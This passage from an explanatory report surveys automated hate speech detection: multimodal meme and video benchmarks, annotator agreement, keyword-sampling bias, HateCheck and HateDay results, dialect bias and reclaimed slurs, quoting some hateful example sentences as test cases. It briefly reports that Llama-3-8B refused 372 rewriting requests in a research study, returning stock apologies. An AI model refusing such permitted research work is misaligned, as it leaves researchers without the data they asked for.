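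*Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also splits training into stages: background facts about the memes, then verdicts, then the cases the model was least sure about. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, reached 80.2% this way, compared with 72.2% when trained on verdicts alone and 67.0% when trained to explain and judge at once. The other leading systems in the comparison, from 2025 and 2026, had an accuracy or macro F1 of about 80–81%. Not all of these scores come from the same test memes, so differences of a point or two mean little. The comparison leaves out closed commercial models because their safety filters may block discussion of very harmful memes.

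The best systems now score within a few points of humans. At the 0.7% prevalence used earlier, however, a classifier that correctly labels 80% of hateful memes and 80% of harmless ones would have a precision below 3%. Precision on a real platform should be higher, because most harmless memes there are easier to classify than the confounders, but the benchmark does not measure how much higher.

A model trained on one collection of memes may perform poorly on another. Mei and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on Hateful Memes and tested it on HarMeme, a collection about COVID-19. It classified 48.5% of the memes correctly, compared with 79.1% after fine-tuning on HarMeme. The researchers' method reached 81.9% without retraining by comparing each new meme with similar labelled ones.

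Some failures come from misunderstanding irony rather than poor image recognition. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a vision-language model accurately described a meme about a family trip in Mexico but missed the cruel joke. The best model tested had an F1 of only 0.62 on hateful memes, even with a few examples in its prompt.

### Speech, sound and moving pictures

A video can express hate through speech, lyrics, a gesture such as a Nazi salute, or text on the screen. The usual first step is to transcribe the speech with speech recognition software and give the transcript to a text classifier. The survey *Recent Advances in Online Hate Speech Moderation* (Hee, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) points out that a transcript loses the speaker's tone and the background sound, both of which can change what the words mean. For example, "What lovely neighbours" has the same transcript whether the speaker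 means it as a compliment or a sneer.

In *HateMM*, Das, Raj and colleagues (2023) measured what each modality contributes to detecting hateful videos. They searched BitChute, a lightly moderated video site popular with the far right, for slurs and other derogatory terms. Two annotators watched each video and applied a definition drawn from YouTube's policy, and an expert settled disagreements. The dataset has 1,083 videos (about 43 hours), 431 of them hateful.

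The researchers gave transcripts to text classifiers such as BERT. For audio, one method reduced each soundtrack to 40 numbers that describe how its energy is spread across low and high frequencies. For vision, they took up to 100 frames from each video, converted each frame to a list of numbers, and fed these lists in sequence to a network that can learn from sequences. The table shows the best model for each channel and the best combination.

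| Channel | Macro F1 | Precision, hateful videos | Recall, hateful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.733 | 0.753 | 0.577 |
| Audio | 0.669 | 0.629 | 0.559 |
| Images | 0.733 | 0.695 | 0.656 |
| All three | 0.790 | 0.742 | 0.758 |

The combination found many more of the hateful videos than the transcript alone, at almost the same precision. This may be because different videos express hate in different channels. The audio classifier detected a Ku Klux Klan member shouting abuse that the other two missed. Only the text classifier detected a man insulting Jews in a calm voice. In another video, a group yelled a racist song in front of a Nazi flag. The transcript was wrong, but the video could still be identified as hateful from either the shouting or the flag.

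The combined system joins the numbers from the three channels and, as Das and colleagues describe it, finally takes their weighted sum. It can therefore add up evidence, but like late fusion it would have difficulty with a video whose pictures and words are hateful only together. The dataset is also skewed towards videos with obvious signals, because the researchers found them by searching for slurs. Their analysis suggests that the hateful videos had cleaner sound than the others, so an audio classifier might partly learn to detect the recording habits of BitChute's more practised uploaders.

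Some video tests measure the detection of offensive content more than the detection of hate. MultiHateClip, a later dataset, labels hateful and offensive videos separately, and of its 1,000 English-language videos, 82 are hateful and 256 are offensive. According to *Multimodal Hate Detection Using Dual-Stream Graph Neural Networks* (2025), researchers combine these labels for the yes-or-no test. About three-quarters of the videos a classifier must find are then offensive but not hateful, so it could score well while missing most of the hateful ones.

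### Errors in transcripts

About 22% of the words in HateMM's transcripts were not in a standard English dictionary. Some were probably names or slang, but Das and colleagues considered the transcripts noisy and found that the text classifier worked best on clean ones.

Misrecognised slurs are especially damaging. The task in *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models* (Oshima, Hosoda and Iiguni, 2026) was to replace hateful words with asterisks. In one example, the speech recognition model Whisper transcribed a racist slur as "knitter", so the text classifier received a strange but harmless sentence and hid nothing. This combination of Whisper and BERT correctly hid 36.7% of the hateful words.

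The figure rose to 54.4% with the same kind of text classifier after the researchers trained Whisper on computer-generated hate speech. It reached 58.6% when they connected the retrained Whisper directly to a large language model, which transcribed the sentence and hid the hateful words in one step, but this version still missed about four in ten. The test used a synthetic voice reading 300 sentences chosen to exclude slang and emoticons, so it lacked the accents, music and shouting that make real recordings harder.

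### The same memes in five countries

In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) tested whether people from different countries agree on which memes are hateful. They took 300 memes from an English-language website, translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had native speakers check the translations. At least five people from each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then judged each meme in their own language. All of them received the UN's definition of hate speech, and the majority in each country decided that country's label for the meme.

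American annotators labelled 51% of the memes hateful, and Chinese annotators labelled 63% hateful. On average, the labels from two countries matched on 74% of the memes. Agreement was highest between the United States and Germany, at 78%, and lowest between the United States and India, at 67%. The labels from all five countries matched on only 44% of the memes.

Only the German annotators considered a meme with the caption "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful. On New Year's Eve 2015, people in Cologne reported hundreds of sexual offences, which set off a dispute about Germany's refugee policy. Someone who does not know this has little reason to see the caption as an attack on refugees.

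Annotators also disagreed for reasons other than nationality. When the researchers formed random groups from annotators of all five countries, two groups agreed on about 79% of the memes. Agreement fell by a further 5 percentage points on average because of differences between countries, and by 12 points for the United States and India. Seven people with ties to both countries explained why the labels differed. About 85% of their explanations concerned culture, such as social norms or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries, and 5% concerned language errors.

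The researchers then asked five large vision-language models to judge the memes without training examples, varying the language and whether the prompt repeated the caption. In 42 of the 50 combinations, the model agreed with the American labels more often than with any other country's. GPT-4o, given the English versions, matched 75.8% of the American labels but 63.1% of the Indian ones. The low share of memes that Americans called hateful does not explain this. Chinese annotators called the most memes hateful, and the model still matched their labels more often than the Indian ones. Prompting in the country's main language did not remove the bias, and naming the country in the prompt tended to lower accuracy slightly.

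Bui and colleagues acknowledge that all the memes came from one mainly English-language site. Annotators outside the United States were mostly judging jokes from abroad, so the results may not show how well the models would do on memes that people in India or Mexico make for each other.

### Memes with the posts around them

People usually share a meme with a comment, and the comment may change the meme's meaning. For *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026) collected memes and their posts from X, the Chinese network Weibo and the politics board of 4chan, a forum with little moderation. Three vision-language models produced initial labels, people reviewed the cases where these labels differed, and three graduates voted on the results. The final dataset, M³, has 2,455 memes, of which 1,318 are hateful.

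The researchers tested models on the memes alone and then with the posts, without training them for the task. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Accuracy, alone → with post | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.3% → 86.5% | 91.2% → 86.6% | 90.7% → 88.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.8% → 86.0% | 91.8% → 87.1% | 82.9% → 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% → 85.5% | 94.2% → 83.7% | 80.1% → 89.5% |
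| Gemini 3 | 67.0% → 73.4% | 92.8% → 86.4% | 41.7% → 59.9% |

Three of the four models found more of the hateful memes when they had the post, but they also wrongly flagged more memes as hateful. Xing and colleagues concluded that models struggle to use the post and are not ready to replace human moderators, which is a broader claim than their table supports. For Gemini 3, which had flagged very few memes without the post, the gain clearly outweighed the added errors. Even with the posts, however, it found only 17% of the hateful memes from Weibo and 11% of those from X. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and Gemini 3 from November 2025, so these figures do not describe the best models of late 2026.

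How the labels were made also affects the comparison. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the most accurate model, was one of the three that proposed the labels. The researchers also reported that most models were worse at naming the type of hate when they were given the post. But the labelling models were instructed to rely on the content of the image when choosing those types. A model that made good use of the post could therefore be marked wrong because the labels were based largely on the image.

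### Labels for violence

Hee and colleagues list 14 public datasets of images, video or audio, and none of them labels the danger of violence separately from hate. Some label violence as a type of hate, such as MAMI, a collection of memes about women, which treats it as a form of misogyny. A collection of 800 memes is labeled for aggression, but a meme can be aggressive without making anyone more likely to commit violence. MMHS150K, which has 150,000 tweets with images, divides attacks by target, such as race or religion, according to *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024).

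M³, which is too recent to be in the survey, has a violence category, but annotators could use it only for memes they had already labelled hateful. It also covers online harassment, and one of its published examples encourages suicide. Hateful Memes is even less suitable for studying dangerous speech, because its makers discarded calls to violence before they built the collection. Violent speech still accounts for 9.6% of the hateful memes in the part they analysed.

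An altered kidnapping video spread in India before mobs killed people there. It attacked no protected group, so annotators using HateMM's definition would have had to label it non-hateful, and a classifier trained on such labels would learn not to flag it.

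## Datasets, labels and performance on real posts

To train a classifier, someone has to choose posts and decide how to label them. These choices also affect the classifier's test scores, because developers usually test it on other posts from the same collection.

### From raw posts to labels

To train a classifier for a discussion forum, a team samples posts and writes guidelines that define hate speech and cover difficult cases, such as quoted slurs. Usually three or more annotators label each post independently, and the majority decides. The classifier typically learns only the majority label, so a post such as "Those people are ruining our town" is recorded as not hateful whether one annotator in three found it hateful or none did.

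Researchers report how often annotators agree, but a plain percentage is misleading when hate is rare. Two people who each mark a random 10% of posts as hateful will agree on about 82% of them, because both usually answer "harmless". Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose annotators A and B label the same 100 posts:

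| | B: hateful | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 6 | 4 |
| A: harmless | 4 | 86 |

Two annotators labeled 100 posts and agreed on 92, so observed agreement is 0.92. Each marked 10% of the posts hateful. By chance, both would choose "hateful" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the posts and "harmless" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. This describes their agreement better than 92% does, since they agreed on only 6 of the 14 posts that either marked hateful.

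Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups. Neither measures whether the labels are right. For example, the workers who labelled the tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset tended to treat sexist words as offensive rather than hateful, and doing so more consistently would have raised their kappa.

### Guidelines that impose a definition and guidelines that ask for opinions

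Low agreement can mean that annotators were careless, that the guidelines were vague, or that people disagree about what is hateful. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should decide in advance whether they want such disagreement. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators set aside their own views and apply a single definition, whereas under descriptive guidelines they label according to those views.

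To show the difference, the researchers had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two decided whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, one with only a short definition and the other with detailed guidelines.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
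|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators who were given a short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own opinions, and the two groups disagreed about much the same tweets. If a dataset's annotators received only a sentence or two of definition, their labels may therefore mostly reflect their own views, even if the accompanying paper describes the labels as based on the definition.

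Prescriptive labels suit a platform that needs a classifier to enforce its policy. If two annotators disagree, one of them has made a mistake or the guidelines need more detail, and the team can fix either. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them. But no guidelines cover every post, as Meta's unclear treatment of "I hate Muslims" shows. Whoever writes the guidelines also decides whose idea of hate speech the classifier will enforce.

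Descriptive labels work more like an opinion survey. A researcher can use them to find out which posts divide people, or to train a classifier that predicts what share of readers would object to a post. Here kappa indicates how contested the subject is and is a poor measure of the quality of the work. A majority vote would discard the information the researcher set out to collect, because a post that nine people in 20 found hateful would get the same label as one that nobody did.

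The main difficulty with descriptive labels is cost, because representing a population takes more than three annotators. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people but could cover only 15 examples. Descriptive labels could still be useful for dangerous speech if the annotators belong to its audience, because that audience's reaction is part of what an analyst needs to know.

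### How keyword searches distort a dataset

Random sampling is expensive because hate speech is rare. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, a team would have to label about 143,000 posts to find 1,000 hateful ones. With three annotators per post, it would pay for about 429,000 judgments. Most teams therefore look for posts that are likely to be abusive.

In boosted random sampling, researchers start with a random sample and add to it, for example with comments by users whom moderators have blocked. Others collect only posts that match chosen words or topics, which Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, call biased sampling. Davidson and colleagues did this with Hatebase terms. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) reports that, of the three collections it compared, theirs had the broadest coverage of slurs and profanity.

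A 2020 review covered 63 such datasets, according to *A survey on multi-lingual offensive language detection* (Mnassri et al., 2024). The table compares four widely used ones with HateDay, a random sample that Tonneau, Liu and colleagues built to measure how well classifiers perform on ordinary posts (*HATEDAY*, 2024).

| Dataset | Source | Size | Labels | Sampling | Share abusive or hateful | Language |
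|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Twitter | 16,165 | Racist, sexist, neither | Search terms | 35.3% | English |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2017 | Twitter | 24,802 | Hate speech, offensive, neither | Hatebase terms | 5% hateful, 76% offensive | English |
| Jigsaw's Kaggle competition, 2018 | Wikipedia discussions | 312,737 | Toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult, identity hate | Boosted random | 9.6% | English |
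| Founta and colleagues, 2018 | Twitter | 59,357 | Abusive, hateful, spam, normal | Boosted random | 14.1% | English |
| HateDay, 2024 | Twitter | 240,000 | Hateful, offensive, neutral | Random | 0.7% hateful | Eight languages |

The sizes and shares given for the datasets from Waseem and Hovy, the Kaggle competition, and Founta and colleagues describe the versions that Wiegand and colleagues used, which merge all kinds of abuse into one category. Wiegand and colleagues noticed that a simple classifier did surprisingly well on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Only 44% of the abusive tweets contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms, which should have made them hard to detect, but the classifier's macro F1 was 80.5 out of 100.

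The classifier had learned to treat words about football commentary as signs of abuse. Waseem and Hovy's searches had brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and a large share of these were sexist. As a result, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in their dataset. In Founta and colleagues' dataset, also collected from Twitter, the top ten were nearly all slurs, insults and swear words.

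Wiegand and colleagues then gave the classifier 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most about 5% were abusive. When the researchers removed 25 topic words from the original data, macro F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. When they removed the 17 search terms instead, it fell to 76.3.

One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the dataset, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising those three people's usual subjects and phrasing. Two research teams reported that information about authors improved detection, but both tested this only on the same dataset.

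Testing on a different dataset reveals such shortcuts. A classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments got a macro F1 of 85.8 on Founta and colleagues' tweets, while one trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets got 60.9. Differences in definition may explain part of that gap, since a classifier trained only on racism and sexism has had little chance to learn about other insults, which Founta and colleagues also counted as abuse. However, such differences cannot explain the football tweets.

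Developers can reduce the problem by limiting the number of posts per author and by adding random posts that contain the overrepresented words. Random tweets about football are mostly harmless, so the classifier learns from them that the word "football" is not evidence of abuse. Dixon and colleagues likewise added harmless examples containing identity terms.

### HateCheck

Even a good score on a second dataset does not show which kinds of post a classifier gets wrong. Röttger and colleagues designed HateCheck (2021) to identify these errors. It uses short, artificial test cases, each aimed at a known difficulty. The invented pairs below illustrate the method.

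| Difficulty | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "No immigrant deserves to live here" | "No immigrant deserves to live in fear" |
| Quotation and counter-speech | "Women are stupid" | "Saying 'women are stupid' is pathetic" |
| Profanity | "I hate those damn Muslims" | "I love this damn town" |
| Target | "Disabled people are vermin" | "Rats are vermin" |

A classifier that relies on the word "vermin" will flag both sentences in the last row, and one that ignores the word will miss the hateful sentence. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the English version has 3,728 cases and covers women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. It repeats 421 sentence templates with every group, so a tester can see whether a classifier catches an attack on Muslims but misses the same attack on disabled people.

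HateCheck is good for finding a classifier's particular weaknesses but poor for predicting how it will perform on a platform. Real posts are longer and messier, and they often refer to things outside the text. Hateful cases are also far more common in HateCheck than on any platform. Of the 421 repeated templates, 325 are hateful, so at least 2,275 of the 3,728 cases are hateful. A program that ranked the cases at random would therefore have an average precision of at least 61%.

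### HateDay

Tonneau and colleagues started from all 375 million tweets posted in a 24-hour period in September 2022. They dropped retweets and drew 20,000 random tweets in each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They also drew 20,000 tweets from users in each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States.

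Three annotators practised on older datasets, 100 posts at a time, until their chance-corrected agreement reached 0.7. They then labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under detailed prescriptive guidelines. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but almost all of the tweets were plainly harmless, so high agreement was to be expected.

On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones everywhere, by a ratio that ranged from 2.5 in French to 19 in Portuguese.

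The researchers used HateDay to test up to five of the most downloaded open-source classifiers for each language or country, Perspective's identity attack score, and two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. They also ran these programs on older academic datasets and on HateCheck, which was available in six of the languages. Average precision across all the programs was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

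The next table shows the program with the highest average precision on HateDay in each language, which was Perspective in every language except German. The second column gives the number of labelled posts in existing academic datasets for that language.

| Language | Labelled academic posts | HateCheck | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 464,260 | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| English | 590,142 | 95.1% | 10.1% |
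| French | 18,071 | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| German | 60,680 | 97.2% | 19.3% |
| Indonesian | 14,306 | not available | 11.1% |
| Portuguese | 43,222 | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 34,811 | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| Turkish | 115,408 | not available | 6.5% |

No program in any language or country reached 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold. The highest F1 was 0.47, for tweets from India. One open-source Indonesian classifier had an average precision of 90.2% on academic data but 3.5% on HateDay. High scores on academic data are still common, as in Nge and colleagues' results for Gab and Reddit, but they are a poor guide to how the same model would perform on a random day's posts.

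Some of the fall from 87.2% to 9.4% would have happened even if the programs had made errors at the same rates on every test, because hateful posts are much rarer in HateDay than in HateCheck. Random ranking would score about 0.7% on HateDay, so 9.4% is roughly 13 times the score expected by chance, whereas 87.2% on HateCheck is less than one and a half times the score expected by chance. The comparison therefore shows how much less useful the programs are to a platform, where hateful posts are as rare as in HateDay, but not how much worse they are at judging a given real post.

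### Why harmless tweets outrank hateful ones

The largest identifiable cause of low precision was offensive language mistaken for hate speech. On average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. A tweet such as "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" has the tone and some of the vocabulary of hate speech. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the top of the ranking in English, Arabic and Portuguese, and in the American and Kenyan samples.

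Davidson and colleagues had found the same confusion in 2017, but random samples make it worse in one respect. Almost every tweet in their collection contained a listed term, so the classifier had to classify few ordinary tweets. On a real platform, it must pick out hateful posts from a much larger number of rude ones and an enormous number of neutral ones.

Some high-scoring neutral tweets mentioned hate speech without expressing it, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Even a phrase that calls for murder does not prove that a tweet is hateful. To check whether Twitter was removing the worst posts within minutes, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, searched the full day's tweets for nine such phrases in four languages, including "kill all Jews". Only five of the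 90 matches were genuine violent hate speech, so a lexicon of these phrases would have had a precision of about 6%.

Other tweets labeled neutral were replies that might have been hateful, but the annotators could not see the original posts. A classifier that gave one of these replies a high score may have been right, because annotators sometimes chose "neutral" only because the text alone was not enough to judge.

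In 10 of the 12 samples, attacks on political groups made up a larger share of the hateful tweets the programs missed than of all hateful tweets. The same was true of attacks based on gender in seven samples. The programs also tended to miss tweets that the annotators had disagreed about.

Academic datasets contain relatively little political hate, and Tonneau and colleagues found that detection worked better where the targets of hate in those datasets resembled the targets in real posts (correlation 0.76). The number of labelled posts did not correlate significantly with performance. In the table, for example, Arabic has about 25 times as many labelled posts as French but a much lower score. These correlations rest on only 12 samples, and prevalence may explain part of them. A more common category is easier to score well on, and India had both the most hate speech and the highest average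 precision, 42.9%.

### What HateDay leaves uncertain

Because hate speech was rare, some results depend on very few tweets. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, and Perspective's average precision on that sample was 9.1%, plus or minus 6.1 percentage points. All the tweets came from one day on one platform. The classifiers also used only the text, while a platform can use a person's history, the conversation and reports from other users.

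The open-source classifiers were those available in August 2024. The test particularly disadvantaged the language models. Each had 8 billion adjustable weights, far fewer than the largest models of the time. The researchers asked each model three times whether a post was hateful or non-hateful, without defining the terms, and used the share of "hateful" answers as the post's score. Only four scores were possible, so thousands of tweets tied, whereas the other classifiers could rank almost every tweet. The language models' poorer performance is therefore weak evidence that such models are worse at recognising hate.

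HateDay also counts attacks on political groups as hate speech, including one that called Greens vermin. Such attacks made up 66% of the hateful tweets in German. Norway, Meta and YouTube do not protect political affiliation, so a classifier that correctly applied any of their definitions would have scored lower on HateDay for not flagging these tweets.

The 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues enlarged the collection to 540,000 tweets and labelled them under Twitter's September 2022 policy, which did not protect political groups. The measured prevalence of hate speech across the eight languages was lower than in the smaller collection, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as 0.42% in the main text and 0.29% in the supplement. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish.

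The best trained classifiers did no better under these labels. Their mean average precision across the eight languages was 15%, compared with 18% under HateDay's broader definition, and ranged from 2% in Turkish to 31% in French. Political targets therefore cannot be the main reason the scores were so low. This does not prove that political hate is as easy to detect as other kinds, because rarer categories tend to produce lower scores.

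The change of definition had a much larger effect in Nigeria. One open-source classifier had reached 30.9% there on HateDay, whose guidelines drew partly on the definition used to train that classifier. Under Twitter's policy, no trained classifier scored above 5% on Nigerian tweets. The sample contains few hateful tweets, but a drop this large suggests that the classifier's advantage depended heavily on sharing a definition with the annotators.

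### A stronger model on the same day's tweets

The 2026 study also tested GPT-5.1, a much more capable model than those in the original comparison. OpenAI released it well after the tweets appeared. The researchers gave it a definition of hate speech but did not train it on labelled examples. GPT-5.1 had high recall but very low precision: it found many of the hateful tweets but also flagged a large number of harmless ones.

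The instructions may have contributed to this. They listed "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as a common form of hate speech, while the annotators looked for direct attacks and the promotion of violence. A model that followed the instructions would have flagged some tweets that the annotators correctly passed under their own guidelines. The researchers tried only one prompt, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the result does not show how well the best models of late 2026 could classify these tweets.

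Even imprecise classifiers can help human reviewers by putting likely hate near the top of a list. In the 2026 study, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. But on HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues calculated that moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets (5.1 million a day in English) to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. Reviewing 1% would catch only 20–40% of them in most languages and countries.

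Platforms can reduce the work by concentrating on posts that people respond to. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had received no likes, replies or shares ten minutes after posting. Tonneau and colleagues simulated ranking tweets by hate score and early engagement, with three moderators reviewing each one. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in the eight languages would have cost 2.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, while finding 80% of the hateful tweets would have cost about 61%.

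The lower figure is based on the assumptions that moderators act soon after a tweet appears and that early engagement reliably predicts who will see it. It also depends on Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026 and was the best trained classifier in all but one of the 12 samples. For dangerous speech, engagement is a less reliable guide to which posts matter. A rumour that reaches only a few frightened people in one village may get no likes, and a system that ranks posts by engagement would put it near the bottom.

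## Dialect, coded words and local knowledge

A classifier learns how people used words in its training posts. The people who write and read a new post may use those words differently because they speak another dialect, belong to the group that a slur names, share a code, or live in another country. Someone who knows the community will often notice the difference, but a classifier trained on other people's language may miss it. It can then remove a community's harmless posts and allow posts that threaten that community.

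### African American English

Someone might answer a friend's joke with "You a fool for that, I'm dead." This is affectionate praise in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them, in which speakers can leave out "are". An annotator who doesn't know the dialect may read the reply as an insult followed by a remark about death.

Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, showed how misreadings of dialect enter training data. They used a program to estimate from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English, and compared the estimates with the labels in existing datasets. In the 2017 collection that separates hate speech from offensive language, the estimates had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label and −0.06 with the "hate speech" label. Models trained on such data were up to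 twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. The bias in that collection therefore mainly affects whether tweets are labelled offensive or harmless, but it still matters for hate speech detection because classifiers often mistake offensive posts for hateful ones.

A correlation alone does not prove that the annotators were wrong. The tweets in the 2017 collection came from a search for listed slurs, which could have brought in an unusual selection of tweets in the dialect. Sap et al. therefore told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, and those annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The words had not changed, so at least part of the original rating came from unfamiliarity with the dialect. Other teams' labels had the same problem. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya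 and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five classifiers tended to flag African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than standard American English.

Hiring more Black annotators may not be enough to remove bias against African American English from the labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that annotators' own race did not affect their ratings of posts in the dialect, but that those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate such posts as racist.

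Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to remove the bias during training instead. In adversarial training, one part of a neural network learns to detect abuse while another part, the adversary, tries to guess the dialect from the first part's internal numbers. A common version adjusts the first part's weights to reduce this quantity:

error on abuse labels − λ × adversary's error on dialect

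The minus sign rewards the network when the adversary guesses the dialect badly, so the network discards information that reveals the dialect but does little to identify abuse. Xia and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged far fewer texts in African American English, and its overall performance fell only slightly. That drop may not mean the classifier became worse at detecting abuse. If the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels, a classifier that corrected the bias completely would score lower.

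### Telling a model who is speaking

Signs of a speaker's ethnicity can change whether a large language model classifies a sentence as hateful. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) took 3,000 English sentences, 600 of them hateful, from sites such as Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They added signs of ethnicity either by putting a phrase such as "The Indian person said" before the sentence or by having a small language model, Llama-3-8B, rewrite it in a dialect. The dialect version of "Let's go eat food today", for example, might begin with the Hindi phrase "Chalo na". They did this for five ethnicities and asked four models whether each version was hateful. The table shows how often the answer differed from the answer for the original sentence.

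| Model | African American speaker named | British speaker named | African American dialect | British dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.7% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.3% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

In all four models, naming an African American speaker changed more verdicts than naming a speaker of any other ethnicity, but in Llama-3-70B and GPT-4-turbo the differences between ethnicities were less than one percentage point.

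The dialect versions changed more verdicts in every model except Llama-3-8B, but those figures are less reliable because the rewriting sometimes changed the meaning. In one published example, a wish to shoot some children became, in "British" English, a wish to give them a "bashing". Llama-3-8B also refused 372 of the 15,000 rewrites and returned a stock apology instead. If the researchers kept these apologies in the data, a model that correctly labelled one harmless would count as having changed its verdict. It is also unclear whether verdicts changed more often for harmless sentences or hateful ones, because the paper reports both results in different places.

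The published version of the study, by Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), tested three large language models and one smaller model. It again found that dialect changed more verdicts than a named identity did, and that larger models were more consistent. The models in the 2024 version are well out of date, so its percentages are weak evidence about current models.

### Reclaimed slurs

It is sometimes right to judge the same words differently depending on the speaker. Gay people may use an anti-gay slur to express pride or affection, and the same word from a stranger can be an attack. Classifiers have been bad at telling these uses apart. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, point out that all four models in the original HateCheck study classified most reclaimed slurs as hateful, with accuracies between roughly 18% and 40%, although they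 classified harmless profanity almost perfectly. The paper also cites a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity service rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults to cope with hostility, and the service scored these as real insults.

In 2026, 19 teams competed in MultiPRIDE to build programs that recognise reclaimed slurs. The organisers gathered 4,983 posts containing terms for LGBTQ+ people (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*). Five native speakers judged whether each post reclaimed the term, and the majority decided. The organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+.

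The table shows annotator agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The last column comes from one entrant's paper, *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026), because macro F1 does not show how well a program does on the rare reclaimed posts.

| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Annotator agreement | Best macro F1 | One entrant's F1 on reclaimed posts |
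|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 19% | 0.60 | 0.898 | 0.81 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.778 | 0.52 |
| English | 1,711 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.642 | 0.31 |

In English, that entrant found about a third of the reclaimed posts, and seven in ten of the posts it labelled as reclaimed were not reclaimed. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance, so probably no program could do very well against these labels.

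The Italian result is less impressive than it looks because a program could classify many of the posts correctly by memorising single words. In the test set, "forcio", apparently a respelling of a common slur, occurred in 32 reclaimed posts and no others, while "trans" occurred in 5 reclaimed posts and 451 others. Ferrando and colleagues warn that a program might also rely on words such as "pride" and "rainbow", which they used as search terms to help select the posts. The "not reclaimed" category includes neutral uses as well as attacks, so the scores do not show how many reclaimed posts a hate speech classifier would wrongly remove.

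Macro F1 fell in 15 of the 24 cases where the organisers could compare the same entry with and without writers' profiles, although they had expected the profiles to help. The largest gain was about 0.03. Many profiles contained only something like "Music lover" or "Madrid". A platform could try to infer more from a person's other posts, but it would then be storing guesses about its users' sexuality, which could endanger them in countries that punish homosexuality.

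### Codes that only insiders recognise

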